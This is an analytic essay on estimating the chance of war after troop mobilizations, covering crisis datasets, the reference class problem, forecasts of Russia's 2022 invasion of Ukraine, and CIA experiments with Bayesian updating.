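The count includes only violence that occurred before the crisis ended. On 10 April 1973, Israel put its forces on full alert because it expected an Egyptian attack. No attack came, and the crisis subsided in late June. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Someone who had warned in April of a war within six months would have been right, but the crisis is still recorded in the ICB data as having no violence.

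### Which side attacks

The ICB violence scale covers all the violence in a crisis, whoever committed it. A warning analyst usually wants to know whether the state that moved its troops will attack, but sometimes the other state attacks.

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and separated the trigger, the response of the state that felt threatened, and the first state's reply. In August 2008 Russian troops moved inside South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. The researchers report that Georgia responded the next day by mobilizing and declaring war. In 1981 the US Sixth Fleet sailed into waters in the Gulf of Syrte that Libya claimed, to hold maneuvers. Libya put its forces on full alert, and the United States then shot down two Libyan fighters. Both crises began with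 a nonviolent military move, but Georgian and Libyan analysts would have needed quite different warnings.

They also found that states were more likely to respond nonviolently to a nonviolent challenge when the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. They argue that restraint by a strong state does not look like weakness, so it does not encourage the other side to respond with violence. Another possible explanation is that few governments want to be the first to use force against a superpower. Either way, a weak state that moves its troops may be more likely to be attacked in response. But only five of the 18 relationships they predicted held up, and their data count accusations as well as troop movements as nonviolent challenges, so this finding should be tested with more counts before it is treated as a rule.

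### Mobilizing to be seen and mobilizing to strike

In a *public* mobilization, the state wants its rival or a third party to see the preparations and offer a better deal. *Private* mobilization is meant to win a war, so the state hides as much of it as possible. Lai (2004), in *The Effects of Different Types of Military Mobilization on the Outcome of International Crises*, argued that private mobilization should be more dangerous because one state has committed itself to fighting while the other gets no signal that might persuade it to concede or prepare. He tested this on the ICB data and found that private mobilization was likely to lead to war.

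The result fits common sense and supports Grabo's habit of asking whether secrecy is unusually tight, but hindsight may account for some of it. The ICB data do not record whether a mobilization was public or private, so Lai had to judge this from the project's written summaries of each crisis. The writers knew how each crisis had ended. They had good reason to describe preparations as secret if a surprise attack followed, but they might not have mentioned a discreet troop movement that led nowhere.

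*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes a situation in which a state that has decided to fight behaves like one that has not, in order to catch the other side unprepared. It gives up the chance of winning its demand without a war, since the other side might have agreed had it known how serious the threat was. This reverses most accounts of signaling, in which irresolute states imitate resolute ones. A lack of visible preparation is therefore much less reassuring in this situation.

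Travlos comes closest to counting public mobilizations. He found 68 between the early nineteenth and late twentieth centuries that might have been attempts at bargaining. War followed 16 of them (24%).

The 24% is too low to use as a base rate. Travlos built his list to test an idea about domestic politics, and two of his choices make war look rarer than it was. He searched all the crises and militarized disputes available to him for mobilizations that ended peacefully, but for those that ended in war he relied largely on a random sample of 133 cases from the standard list of wars. His count is therefore nearly complete only for the peaceful endings. If those 133 cases were half of the standard list, for instance, a full search would have found about 32 wars, and the rate would be 32 in 84, or 38%.

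He also dropped about 20 mobilizations that came shortly before a war, because a state that attacks so soon was probably preparing to fight rather than bargain. This is reasonable for his purpose, but on the first day of a call-up nobody knows how soon war will come, and warning analysts most fear the short gaps. Putting those cases back gives 36 in 88, or 41%. With both corrections, and the same assumption about the sample, the rate is 72 in 124, or 58%. A careful recount could differ substantially from any of these numbers, but it would almost certainly be above 24%.

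In his sample, wars broke out an average of 15 days after mobilization between 1900 and 1930, and 116 days after it between 1930 and 1950. A forecast that covers only the next month would have included most of the earlier wars but missed many of the later ones, so a rate for mobilizations needs a stated period as much as a rate for arms buildups does.

Some of the states on Travlos's list did not want to fight the rival they were mobilizing against. They were too weak, and hoped that the great powers would impose a settlement. Greece tried this in 1880–81, when the Ottoman Empire was refusing to hand over Thessaly, and the great powers made the Ottomans give up the territory without a war. Greece mobilized again in 1897 over Crete, but this time it fought a war and lost.

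Piedmont mobilized in 1859 to provoke Austria into declaring war, so that France would have a reason to join in on Piedmont's side. The case counts as a mobilization followed by war, but an Austrian analyst would have been wrong to take it as a sign that Piedmont was about to attack.

### Whether mobilizing shows that a state will fight

Any government can say that it is ready to fight, so the claim proves little. Mobilizing is expensive and disruptive. According to the *costly signal* argument, a government that did not intend to fight would not accept the expense and disruption, so mobilizing reveals resolve. If this is right, a visible mobilization should have a high likelihood ratio, because governments that intend to fight would order one far more often than governments that do not.

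Travlos notes that mobilizing can cost a state more than a small war. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, explains that the state has to transport, clothe and feed people who would otherwise be at work, in places suited mainly to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon thought that leaders in a crisis rarely worried about the financial cost, and that it was too small to deter a bluffer. The political risk may vary more than the financial cost. *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* reports evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than dictators to lose power because of the spending that wars require. On that evidence, a call-up in Poland should reveal more about the leader's resolve than the same call-up in Belarus. However, a leader who sends the reservists home after a month of talks will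 spend much less than one who fights a war, and a four-day exercise costs almost nothing by comparison.

The argument also requires that unresolved states not mobilize, but some do. Greece mobilized in 1880 without wanting to fight the Ottomans alone. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), the published version of Slantchev's model, shows that bluffing can be a sensible strategy even when mobilizing is costly. The resolved states in Trager's account, meanwhile, avoid mobilizing visibly. Both problems bring the likelihood ratio of a visible mobilization closer to 1.

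Slantchev's main objection is that mobilizing not only uses up money but also makes the state more likely to win, which can change what it wants to do next. In an invented example, a government values a disputed province at 100, expects a war to cost it 20, and has a 10% chance of winning with its peacetime army. Fighting is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and giving up the province is worth 0, so it would rather give up the province. It then spends 10 on a call-up that raises its chance of winning to 60%. Fighting is now worth 60 − 20 = 40, and backing down is still worth 0 because the 10 is gone in either case. Even if the government was bluffing at first, it would now rather fight than back down. Political scientists call this *tying hands*. Travlos adds a domestic reason: preparing for war strengthens the hardliners whose support the leaders need.

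Suppose the rival also values the province at 100 and would also lose 20 by fighting. If it attacks before the call-up is complete, it has a 90% chance of winning, so attacking is worth 90 − 20 = 70. If it waits, it will have to concede at least 40 to keep the peace, which leaves it with at most 60, so it does better to attack at once. *Military Mobilization and Commitment Problems* (Tarar 2013) gives the general condition for a simple model in which neither side has any secrets. War breaks out if and only if the shift in power from mobilizing is greater than the bargaining surplus, which is the total losses the two states would avoid by not fighting. In the example the shift is worth 50 and the surplus is 40. A credible promise not to exploit the new army would prevent the war, but the rival has no reason to believe such a promise. In this kind of war, the rival attacks the state that mobilized,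 and neither side needs to have misunderstood the other.

The states that mobilize most heavily can be among the least likely to end up in a war. In Slantchev's model, states that care little about the issue do not mobilize, and there is no war. States that care a moderate amount may mobilize just enough to make fighting worthwhile, and then attack. Those that care most may mobilize so heavily that the rival gives way. Slantchev uses China's entry into the Korean War to show how this process can go wrong. Each side committed enough to be willing to fight but too little to make the other back down.

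This changes how an analyst should read the 81% of crises with a nonviolent military trigger that never reached serious clashes. Some of the troop movements were surely bluffs or false alarms. In other cases the target may have conceded something because it believed the threat. If Lithuania intends to refuse whatever Belarus might demand, the crises that ended in a concession are a poor guide to what would follow, and the risk after a refusal could be well above 19%. The ICB data include the content and form of each crisis's outcome, so a researcher could try to count the two groups separately.

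## Choosing the past cases to compare a new move with

In early December 2021, Russia had between 70,000 and 90,000 troops near Ukraine. An analyst could have put the chance of an attack at 8%, 21%, 43% or 69%, depending on which past cases they compared the buildup with. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the event itself doesn't determine which class is the right one. John Venn described the problem in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach developed it in the twentieth century.

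*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a standard example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he counts as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. Choosing the narrower group doesn't help, because neither scouts nor Canadians are a subset of the other, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout there.

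Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise under all the main definitions of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and not just under the frequency definition, where many philosophers confine it. An analyst therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the prior a personal judgment, since some set of past cases still has to inform it.

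The table gives rates for several classes that the Russian buildup belonged to or arguably belonged to. Most of the rates come from the counts in the last two sections. The row on Vladimir Putin's decisions comes from a study by Simon Saradzhyan, which Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence* (2022) summarized four weeks before the invasion.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
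| Any two states, in one year | War | about 0.01% |
| Crises since 1945 that began with a nonviolent military move | Full-scale war | about 8% (a rough estimate) |
| The same crises | Serious clashes or war | 19% |
| Confrontations between strategic rivals after a mutual buildup | At least 1,000 deaths | 21% |
| Times Putin probably had to decide whether to send troops abroad | Intervention | 43% (3 of 7) |
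| Crises since 1945 in which leaders saw a threat to the state's existence | Serious clashes or war | 69% |

### Starting from every pair of states

The first row is simple arithmetic. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so if two pairs went to war every year, which is a high estimate, the annual rate would be about 0.01%. Rao calls such a base rate almost useless. Most pairs of countries have no dispute and no forces facing each other, so an analyst who starts from them will find almost every warning hysterical. Rao adds that most published statistical models of conflict nevertheless use all pairs.

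Starting from such a low prior is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that one side masses a large army at the border before half of all wars, and in one of every 5,000 pairs of states that stay at peace that year. The likelihood ratio is then 2,500, which raises the probability of war from 0.01% to 20%, close to the rates for crises and rivals. But if peaceful buildups are five times as common, the result falls to about 5%. Nobody has counted peaceful buildups across all pairs of states, so the analyst would be guessing the number that matters most. In a count of crises, somebody has already counted the peaceful cases. Rao's advice is right for this practical reason.

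Rao's alternative also has a gap, because a case enters the crisis data only when leaders see a heightened risk of fighting. In late January 2022, according to Russia Matters, Kyiv was still playing down the threat of an imminent invasion. An analyst there who wanted to use a crisis rate would first have had to decide that the situation was a crisis, which was much of what the government was arguing about.

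### Buildups that nobody recorded

Counts of crises and disputes leave out buildups that ended before anyone made a threat or became alarmed. Nearly all of those buildups ended peacefully, so omitting them makes attacks look more common than they are. Iakhnis and James (2019) searched for some of these missing cases in *Near crises in world politics*. In a *near crisis*, a government sees a threat to its basic values and has limited time to respond, but does not think that fighting has become more likely. Two researchers searched the news for each month from December 1918 to the end of 2015, the team checked the candidates against academic sources, and an outside expert advised on the cases the team could not settle. The team found 86 near crises that never became crises, compared with 470 cases that did reach the crisis level.

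For a border buildup, the relevant cases are those between neighbors. Iakhnis and James's table lists 321 of 470 crises, or 68%, as between neighbors. They write that only 20% were and find this surprising, but the percentages for neighboring and distant states seem to be swapped. Their table also lists 32 near crises between neighbors. If troop movements started the same share of near crises as of crises, and no near crisis led to serious clashes, adding the 32 would lower the 19% in the table above to about 17%.

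That correction is probably much too small. Many of the near crises have nothing to do with armies, such as a dispute over Canadian fishing grounds and one between Brazil and Argentina over footwear. Iakhnis and James also acknowledge that they have probably missed some mild events, especially in Africa and in the early years, because such events get little press coverage. Neither dataset includes buildups that no government found threatening. If there was one unrecorded peaceful buildup for every recorded crisis that began with a military move, the 19% would fall to 9.5%, and with four it would fall below 4%.

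Some lists have the opposite defect. Before the invasion, a RAND team examined 25 Russian military interventions since 1991 to find out what had led to them. Because every case is an intervention, the list can show that Moscow tended to intervene when it feared losing influence over a neighbor, but not how often it had that fear and did not intervene. Saradzhyan's list is much shorter but includes four decisions not to intervene, so it gives a rate.

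### The outcome, the period and the era

Three forecasting sites defined a Russian invasion of Ukraine differently. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 troops under the Russian flag to enter Ukraine, including the areas that separatists already held. Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, asked whether Russia would invade new territory during 2022. On Good Judgment Open, Nick-Nolan's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO …* (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of sending ground forces of any size into Ukraine. If a single Russian brigade had driven openly into separatist-held Donetsk in March, the answer could have been yes on Good Judgment Open and no on the other two.

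In mid-February, forecasts on the main platforms ranged from about 48% to 60%, and Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, attributed the differences to wording. A base rate also has to match the wording of the question. The 43% in the table covers interventions of every size, so it is too high for a question about 50,000 troops.

The forecast period matters just as much. For example, Russia massed troops near Ukraine in March and April 2021, withdrew some of them, massed troops again from the autumn, and invaded on 24 February 2022. If we count only attacks within six months of a buildup, only the second buildup was followed by an attack, so the rate is one in two. With a twelve-month limit, an attack followed both, so the rate is two in two, although there was only one invasion. A researcher who treated both as a single buildup would record one in one.

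Keeping only recent cases can remove the closest match, even though recent cases seem more relevant than old ones. RAND's cases start in 1991, and Saradzhyan looked only at Putin's decisions. Muzyka (2022), an independent defense analyst, argues in *When Russia Went to War* that the 2022 invasion had more in common with the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 than with Russia's wars in Georgia in 2008 or Ukraine in 2014, because Moscow chose the timing in 2022 but was reacting to events in 2008 and 2014. Muzyka wrote this five months after the invasion, when it was much easier to see which precedents fitted.

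The forecaster Clay Graubard raised a related difficulty in an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2022. For about twenty years the United States had been the only superpower. If invasions are more common when several powers compete, a rate from those years is too low for the years that follow. Graubard would adjust the rate upwards, but no count shows by how much.

### Few cases, and cases that affect each other

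Narrowing a class soon leaves very few cases. Saradzhyan's count of three interventions in seven decisions gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 82% for Putin's true rate of intervening, which excludes hardly anything an analyst might already have believed. If the true rate were 9.9%, the chance of no interventions in seven decisions would be 0.901^7, or 48.2%. The chance of exactly one would be 37.1%, and of exactly two 12.2%. That leaves a 2.5% chance of three or more, and a lower true rate would make that chance smaller. If the true rate were 81.6%, the chance of three or fewer would also be 2.5%.

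Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the seven decisions as independent, though the same man made all of them and could learn from each result. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) describes research by Jonas Driedger that found the Russian leadership accepted more risk with each major attack from Georgia in 2008 to Ukraine in 2022. If so, an average over the whole period understates the danger at its end.

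### Deterrence, heeded warnings and deception

Some buildups end peacefully because the other side deterred an attack. A dataset records these as buildups without an attack, just like bluffs and routine training. Base rates therefore describe what happened after governments responded in their usual ways, by alerting troops, calling allies or threatening sanctions. A rate of 19% would understate the risk to a government that decides to do nothing, because these responses were one of the reasons the rate was that low.

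Warnings cause the same problem. Cohen and O'Brien (2024) report in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that Western intelligence agencies detected signs of a possible attack on Ukraine from late 2021 and made their conclusions public, partly to deter Russia. If Putin had then sent the troops home, nobody could have said with confidence whether the warnings had stopped an invasion or had been wrong from the start. The buildup would have been recorded as one that did not lead to an invasion, and the next analyst's base rate would have been slightly lower.

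An attacker can also make its preparations look like a different class of event. Exercises nearly always end with the troops going home, so calling an invasion buildup an exercise is good cover. In 1968 the Warsaw Pact held an exercise named Šumava in and around Czechoslovakia, officially to practice repelling an enemy attack. According to Muzyka, it brought in far more troops than the Czechoslovak government had agreed to and hid the deployment of others to the border until the invasion on 20 August. In early 2022 Russia used an exercise in Belarus, Allied Resolve, in much the same way. About 70% of the land forces of its Eastern Military District reached Belarus within a month. Russia also announced two withdrawals of troops near Ukraine, but any units that left were outnumbered by new arrivals elsewhere.

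The famous deceptions of 1968 and 2022 barely change the rate for exercises in general, since there have been thousands of ordinary ones. They are a reason to divide the class by features that are hard to fake, such as the size of the force, which in both cases was far larger than the official purpose required. If Minsk's account of their size is accurate, Belarus's four-day drills in September 2026 belong with ordinary exercises, although an analyst would want to check the troop numbers against another source.

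### The two Russian buildups

Russia's spring 2021 buildup was the closest precedent for the winter one. Most of the combat units of the 41st Combined Arms Army moved from Siberia to a training ground south of Voronezh, and other units set up an equipment store in Crimea. *I Was Wrong About Ukraine*, a blog post, puts the total at 100,000 to 120,000 troops, of whom about 80,000 stayed after a partial withdrawal. *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?* (2022) quotes a European Parliament researcher as saying that many observers had dismissed the spring buildup as sabre-rattling. The article also lists nine assessments from 2021 by think tanks and other analysts. It classes two as rating an invasion likely or relatively likely, five as unlikely, and two as possible in the longer run.

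The spring buildup stands out as a precedent because it happened on the same border in the same year, but it is only one case. One buildup without an attack is statistically compatible with a true attack rate anywhere from zero to 97.5%. The spring buildup was also part of the same dispute as the winter one. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, whose analysis Russia Matters also summarized, interpreted it as a warning that had failed to change Ukrainian or NATO policy. If he was right, its peaceful end made war in the winter more likely, because Russia had already tried threats.

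Forecasters who gave numbers disagreed widely. In the table, Metaculus's figures come from its own *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) and from *Ukraine Warcasting*, a post on Alexander's blog that also covers the commentator Richard Hanania and the play-money market Manifold. The last figure for Insight Prediction, a small real-money market, is from *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

| Forecaster | December | January | Early February | Mid-February | Last days |
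|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 35% (12th) | 52% (18th), 44% (31st) | 49% (2nd) | 65% (12th) | 89% (22nd) |
| Graubard | – | 62% (1st) | 88% | over 90% (12th) | 99% (20th or 21st) |
| Hanania | – | – | 65% (2nd) | – | 95% |
| Manifold | – | – | – | 36% (14th) | about 50% |
| Insight Prediction | – | – | – | 22% | 78% |

Graubard lowered his forecast during January because Russia and the United States were holding serious talks, and Metaculus's forecast also fell in the second half of that month. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records did not help. About a week before the invasion, Dempsey reported that Metaculus's skill-weighted forecast was 65%, while the median of all users was 79%.

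Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked international relations scholars at American universities whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops, or in new parts of Ukraine, within a year. Between 16 December and 31 January, 378 scholars answered, of whom 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. But Driedger and Polianskii found that experts who published forecasts overwhelmingly thought an all-out invasion improbable. The two findings are compatible, because a scholar who expected only a limited attack in the Donbas would have answered yes to the poll and still have thought an all-out invasion unlikely.

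### What misled the people who were wrong

Some of them did cite precedents. *Russia's Potential Invasion of Ukraine*, which Artem Kvartalnov of the PIR Center in Moscow published in Modern Diplomacy in January 2022, listed cases where Russia had held back: the 2018 revolution in Armenia and, in 2020, the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the protests in Belarus and the revolution in Kyrgyzstan. It concluded that full-scale war was "neither inevitable nor likely". Looking for cases of restraint was sound, and RAND's list lacked them. But these were upheavals in which Russia might have intervened, and Kvartalnov mentions no Russian army massing at the border in any of them. They were evidence of Russia's general willingness to intervene, but poor evidence of what it does after assembling an invasion force.

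Eugene Chausovsky of the Newlines Institute studied Russia's interventions under Putin and described them in December as conservative and risk-averse. He thought Russia needed five conditions before it would intervene, including a clear trigger and local support, and he saw neither of those two in Ukraine. Russia Matters applied RAND's findings from an overlapping set of interventions and judged an invasion more likely than not. The two analyses drew on largely the same history, but their verdicts depended on which features of it the analysts thought important.

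Saradzhyan's error, so far as it was one, came from evidence specific to the case. His own count gave 43%, higher than Metaculus's forecast a few weeks later. In November he moved away from that figure because Putin had not yet run out of nonmilitary options, and he predicted that there would be no large invasion "just yet". A large invasion began three months later. He may have been right that Putin would exhaust those options first, since Russia's talks with Washington had failed by then, but the situation could change faster than his readers might have assumed.

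Most of the mistaken forecasts that Driedger and Polianskii surveyed relied on the argument that an invasion would harm Russia far too much, through casualties, sanctions and lost domestic support, and that Putin must know this. They didn't rely on a count of past cases or on the troop buildup. The forecasters judged the harm correctly, but they were wrong about how much risk Putin would accept and how badly he would misjudge Ukraine and the West. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster with a strong record, told 80,000 Hours that he had made the same mistake in January, when he essentially reasoned that an invasion made no sense and so probably wouldn't happen. He later wished he had looked for a base rate in databases of wars and invasions, though he thought Ukraine's size made it very different from Russia's earlier targets.

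A base rate would have given such people a reason not to go as low as "very unlikely", the forecast a team at the Institute for the Study of War made in 2021. But it would not have made them expect an invasion, since every rate in the first table is below one half except the 69% for existential crises. Graubard said that base rates strongly influenced his early forecasts about Russia, and that he relied more on the details of the case as he spent more time on it. Those details raised his forecast from 62% to 99%. The invasion alone does not prove that Metaculus's 35% in December was a bad forecast, since events with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time.

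### Ways of choosing a class

Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases for reliable statistics. This is a good first rule, but it is hard to decide how many cases are enough. If 20% of past cases ended in an attack, the 95% interval would be about 8% to 39% with 30 cases and 13% to 29% with 100. Seven cases, as with Putin's decisions, are too few for the percentage to mean much. The rule also fails where two classes overlap. The winter buildup around Ukraine was both a nonviolent military move (19%) and, as it turned out, a threat to the state's existence (69%). A researcher could count the crises with both features in the ICB data, but the sample would probably be small again.

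The two rates average 44%, but the rate for cases with both features need not lie between them. In the rodeo example, Alfred's three rates average 53%, yet the figures show that he must have paid. Nine scouts and 2 Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them was in both groups, and Alfred is the only person who was. Averaging rates for different outcomes is worse, because the result isn't the probability of anything. Giving a range is more honest than averaging because it shows that the rates disagree.

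Statistical models group past cases automatically, and Roth and Tolbert show that this approach can reduce the problem of choosing a comparison group when there are many predictions to make. For example, two models might both correctly predict that 20% of 300 crises will escalate, but for 60 of those crises, one might give a 10% chance of escalation and the other 40%. If the analyst finds that 24 of the 60 escalated, the first model was wrong about that group, and correcting it removes much of the disagreement. Roth and Tolbert argue that by repeating this process, researchers can prevent two equally well-supported models from disagreeing about a large share of cases. The method would suit an agency that scores thousands of small troop movements a year. It can't settle a disagreement about one buildup, and with only 512 international crises recorded in a century, the groups on which two models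 of war disagree will often be too small to test.

The remaining method is to let experts choose the cases. Expert judgment is also part of every other method, because someone has to decide what the model measures and when a sample is large enough. Experts can explain why a feature should matter, as Muzyka does when he separates wars whose timing Moscow chose from wars in which it was responding to events. But they can also pick precedents that suit a view they already hold, and nobody can tell afterwards whether they did. Driedger and Polianskii found that the better forecasts considered several causes and were open about their assumptions. Analysts can apply this to base rates by writing down the class, the outcome and the period before looking up the rate, and by giving the number of cases with the percentage. An analyst who did this in December 2021 might have reported about an 8% chance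 of full-scale war, based on crises that began with a military move, and a 43% chance (with an interval from 10% to 82%) of some intervention, based on seven decisions by Putin.

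## Combining a base rate with evidence about one move

Suppose a rival masses troops near a border, alarming the government on the other side enough for the episode to count as a crisis. About 19% of the crises since 1945 that began with a nonviolent military move reached serious clashes or war. A week later, the rival's army starts requisitioning civilian trucks. If armies do this in 40% of the crises that reach serious clashes or war and in 10% of those that do not (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 4.

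prior odds = 19 to 81

odds after the trucks = (19 × 4) to 81 = 76 to 81

posterior probability = 76 / (76 + 81) = 48%

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such crises, 190 reach serious fighting. The trucks appear in 76 of those and in 81 of the other 810, for a total of 157. So 76 of the 157 crises with trucks reach serious fighting. In log-odds, the sum is −1.45 + 1.39 = −0.06, slightly below even odds.

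The 48%, like the 19%, is the chance of serious fighting started by either side, not the chance that the rival attacks. The likelihood ratio also has to come from crises of the same kind. Taking trucks from farmers is strange in a quiet year, but an army with troops to feed at a border needs trucks whether or not it means to fight. The ratio is therefore probably lower among crises than among ordinary years.

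### Counting the same evidence twice

The 19% base rate already accounts for the troops at the border, but an analyst might count them again because they are the most alarming thing in the file. The analyst might reason that armies mass troops twice as often before an attack as otherwise, and double the odds before considering the trucks. This raises the odds from 19:81 to 38:81 (32%), and the trucks then raise them to 152:81 (65%). Counting the troops twice adds 17 points to the final estimate without any new information.

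A ratio of 2 is reasonable for an analyst whose starting odds date from before the troops moved, but not for one who starts from a rate for crises. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 conference paper by Zlotnick, used that ratio as its example for foreign troops arriving at a border. Rao's 42% for all crises is already too high for a troop movement, and doubling the odds would raise it to 59%, three times the historical rate for such movements. The analyst can still count as evidence whatever distinguishes this massing from a typical one in the class, such as an unusually large force.

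The other common mistake is to treat related reports as independent. If a refugee, a newspaper and a satellite photograph all reveal the same requisitioned trucks, multiplying the odds by 4 for each report raises the 19% to 94%, even though the army has made only one move. Zlotnick's rule was to count events, not reports. Several reports of one event make it more certain that the event happened, so he let them raise a reliability rating between 0 and 1, and then raised the likelihood ratio to that power. With a reliability of 0.5, a ratio of 4 becomes 2, and the 19% rises to 32% instead of 48%. In the CIA's Cuban test, he merged several reports of Cubans hinting at new strength by September and gave them a combined ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, which multiplies the odds by only 1.22.

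Overlap between different events is harder to spot than duplicates. In an example from Zlotnick's 1970 paper, a big power threatens a small neighbor for weeks and then invades. At the start, "no invasion" mostly means that nothing much will happen. After grim warnings, shrill propaganda and military alerts, it can only mean that the big power is applying pressure and will stop short of invading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the power moves troops to the border 90% of the time if it intends to invade, 80% if it intends only pressure, and 5% if it intends neither. If pressure makes up 10% of the no-invasion cases, troops would move in 12.5% of those cases, and the likelihood ratio is 7.2. Once pressure makes up 95% of them, troops would move in 76%, and the ratio is 1.2.

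The same troop movement can be strong evidence in the first week and almost none in the fifth. After an invasion, the movement looks like clear preparation for it, but a bluff would have looked much the same at the time.

### The CIA's trials

Zlotnick's case for the method starts with an experiment in which students at the University of Michigan and elsewhere drew poker chips from a box that was either 60% or 40% red, and gave odds on which box it was. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the redder box by 3/2 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so 12 red and 8 blue chips give (3/2)⁴, or about 5 to 1. The students moved their odds in the right direction but not far enough. People given invented war scenarios also adjusted too little. When their own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 on war, they typically gave 2 to 1, which is 67% instead of 95%. When the ratios implied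 19 to 1 on peace, they gave about 6 to 1. Zlotnick's remedy was for analysts to judge the items one at a time and have a machine combine their judgments.

The comparison with poker chips makes the language model look better than it should. Draws of chips are independent, and the students were told the truth about the colors. Intelligence reports overlap and some are false, so an analyst who revises an estimate less than Bayes' rule prescribes may be roughly allowing for both problems.

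The agency tried the method in 1969, after several intelligence officers warned in August that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. According to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, six senior analysts from six CIA offices put the chance at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85% on 30 August. Each week in September, they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced them. The organizers merged the lists and removed duplicates, such as two descriptions of one Soviet approach to American diplomats. Each analyst then judged how probable each event was if an attack was coming and if one was not. The calculation turned these judgments into a second, Bayesian estimate, which became the prior for the following week.

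For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate was always lower than the intuitive one. No attack came, so the Bayesian estimates were more accurate for those five. For Analyst B, who had started at 85%, the Bayesian estimate was always higher than the intuitive one and therefore less accurate.

This is weak evidence for the method. All six were judging the same month from the same list of events, so the trial has only one outcome. If one method puts the chance of attack at 10% and another at 30%, a quiet month is 90% probable under the first and 70% under the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. By Bayes' rule, it would take 12 independent quiet months to multiply the odds in favor of the first method by 20, and a single attack would cancel the evidence from more than four of those months. A method that lowered every forecast by a few percentage points would also have passed in September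 1969.

Zlotnick recognized that this method is hard to test. Situations usually change little from one week to the next, so trials on current events rarely include the surprises that warnings are meant to catch. Past crises include such surprises, but the people choosing the likelihood ratios for them already know what happened, as they did for Cuba.

Fisk valued the method mainly as a record of how each analyst weighed the evidence, and did not claim that it forecast better. Before the trial, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anybody could see that Analyst B had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while Analyst E had treated it as a powerful sign that there would be no war. A supervisor can use such a record to decide what to ask the analysts, though it does not show who was right.

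The agency later applied the method to the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes regular reports from autumn 1974 to June 1976, for which CIA analysts rated the evidence that Syria or Israel planned to attack within 30 days, or that Egypt planned to disavow its disengagement agreement with Israel. In his worked example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst considers this remark 99% probable if Israel is planning an offensive and 80% probable if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.24, which raises the analyst's estimate from 10% to 12%.

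That seems about right for one speech. But finance ministers repeat themselves, and ten similar remarks entered as independent items would raise the 10% to 48%. Schweitzer asked participants who saw two items as overlapping to rate only one of them, so the correction depends on each analyst noticing the overlap.

He had reservations too. The studies had successfully predicted only non-events, and he wrote that the method's predictive value would be hard to know until an attack happened during a series. The reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, and he thought the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. The calculation treated the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but they could overlap. The charts in the early studies labeled each analyst's line by name, and a few people adjusted their ratios to steer the result, so the project removed the names. Once a hypothesis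 had a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise it.

Old evidence was also a problem, because a March report about what Syria planned for the next 30 days is little help in predicting June. Schweitzer's project therefore dropped evidence after a fixed period and recalculated from the analysts' intuitive starting probabilities, which it updated at intervals. This is sensible, but the evidence never accumulates for long enough to outweigh a bad starting probability.

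None of the starting figures in these trials came from a count of past cases. Zlotnick assumed odds of 1 to 10 for Cuba, Fisk's analysts ranged from 20% to 85%, and Schweitzer's generally gave "no hostilities" between 70% and 95%. The trials tested ways of updating an opinion, so they cannot show whether historical frequencies would have improved the forecasts. They do show that a shared starting point would have removed a large source of disagreement. A probability of 85% is odds of 17 to 3, about 23 times the odds of an analyst who starts at 20%. Even if those two analysts had agreed on every likelihood ratio in September, their odds would still have differed by a factor of about 23 at the end of the month.

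### When the evidence should outweigh the base rate

On the night of 5 October 1973 Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a spy for Israel, met the head of the Mossad in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the Mossad's telegram home, which gives his estimate as "99 percent chances", with one percent for the possibility that President Sadat would change his mind. The telegram also has details that others could check. Almost the whole Egyptian army was at the Suez Canal, warships had left for Tobruk in Libya, and Egyptian airliners due to carry passengers from London and Munich to Cairo had flown to Benghazi empty.

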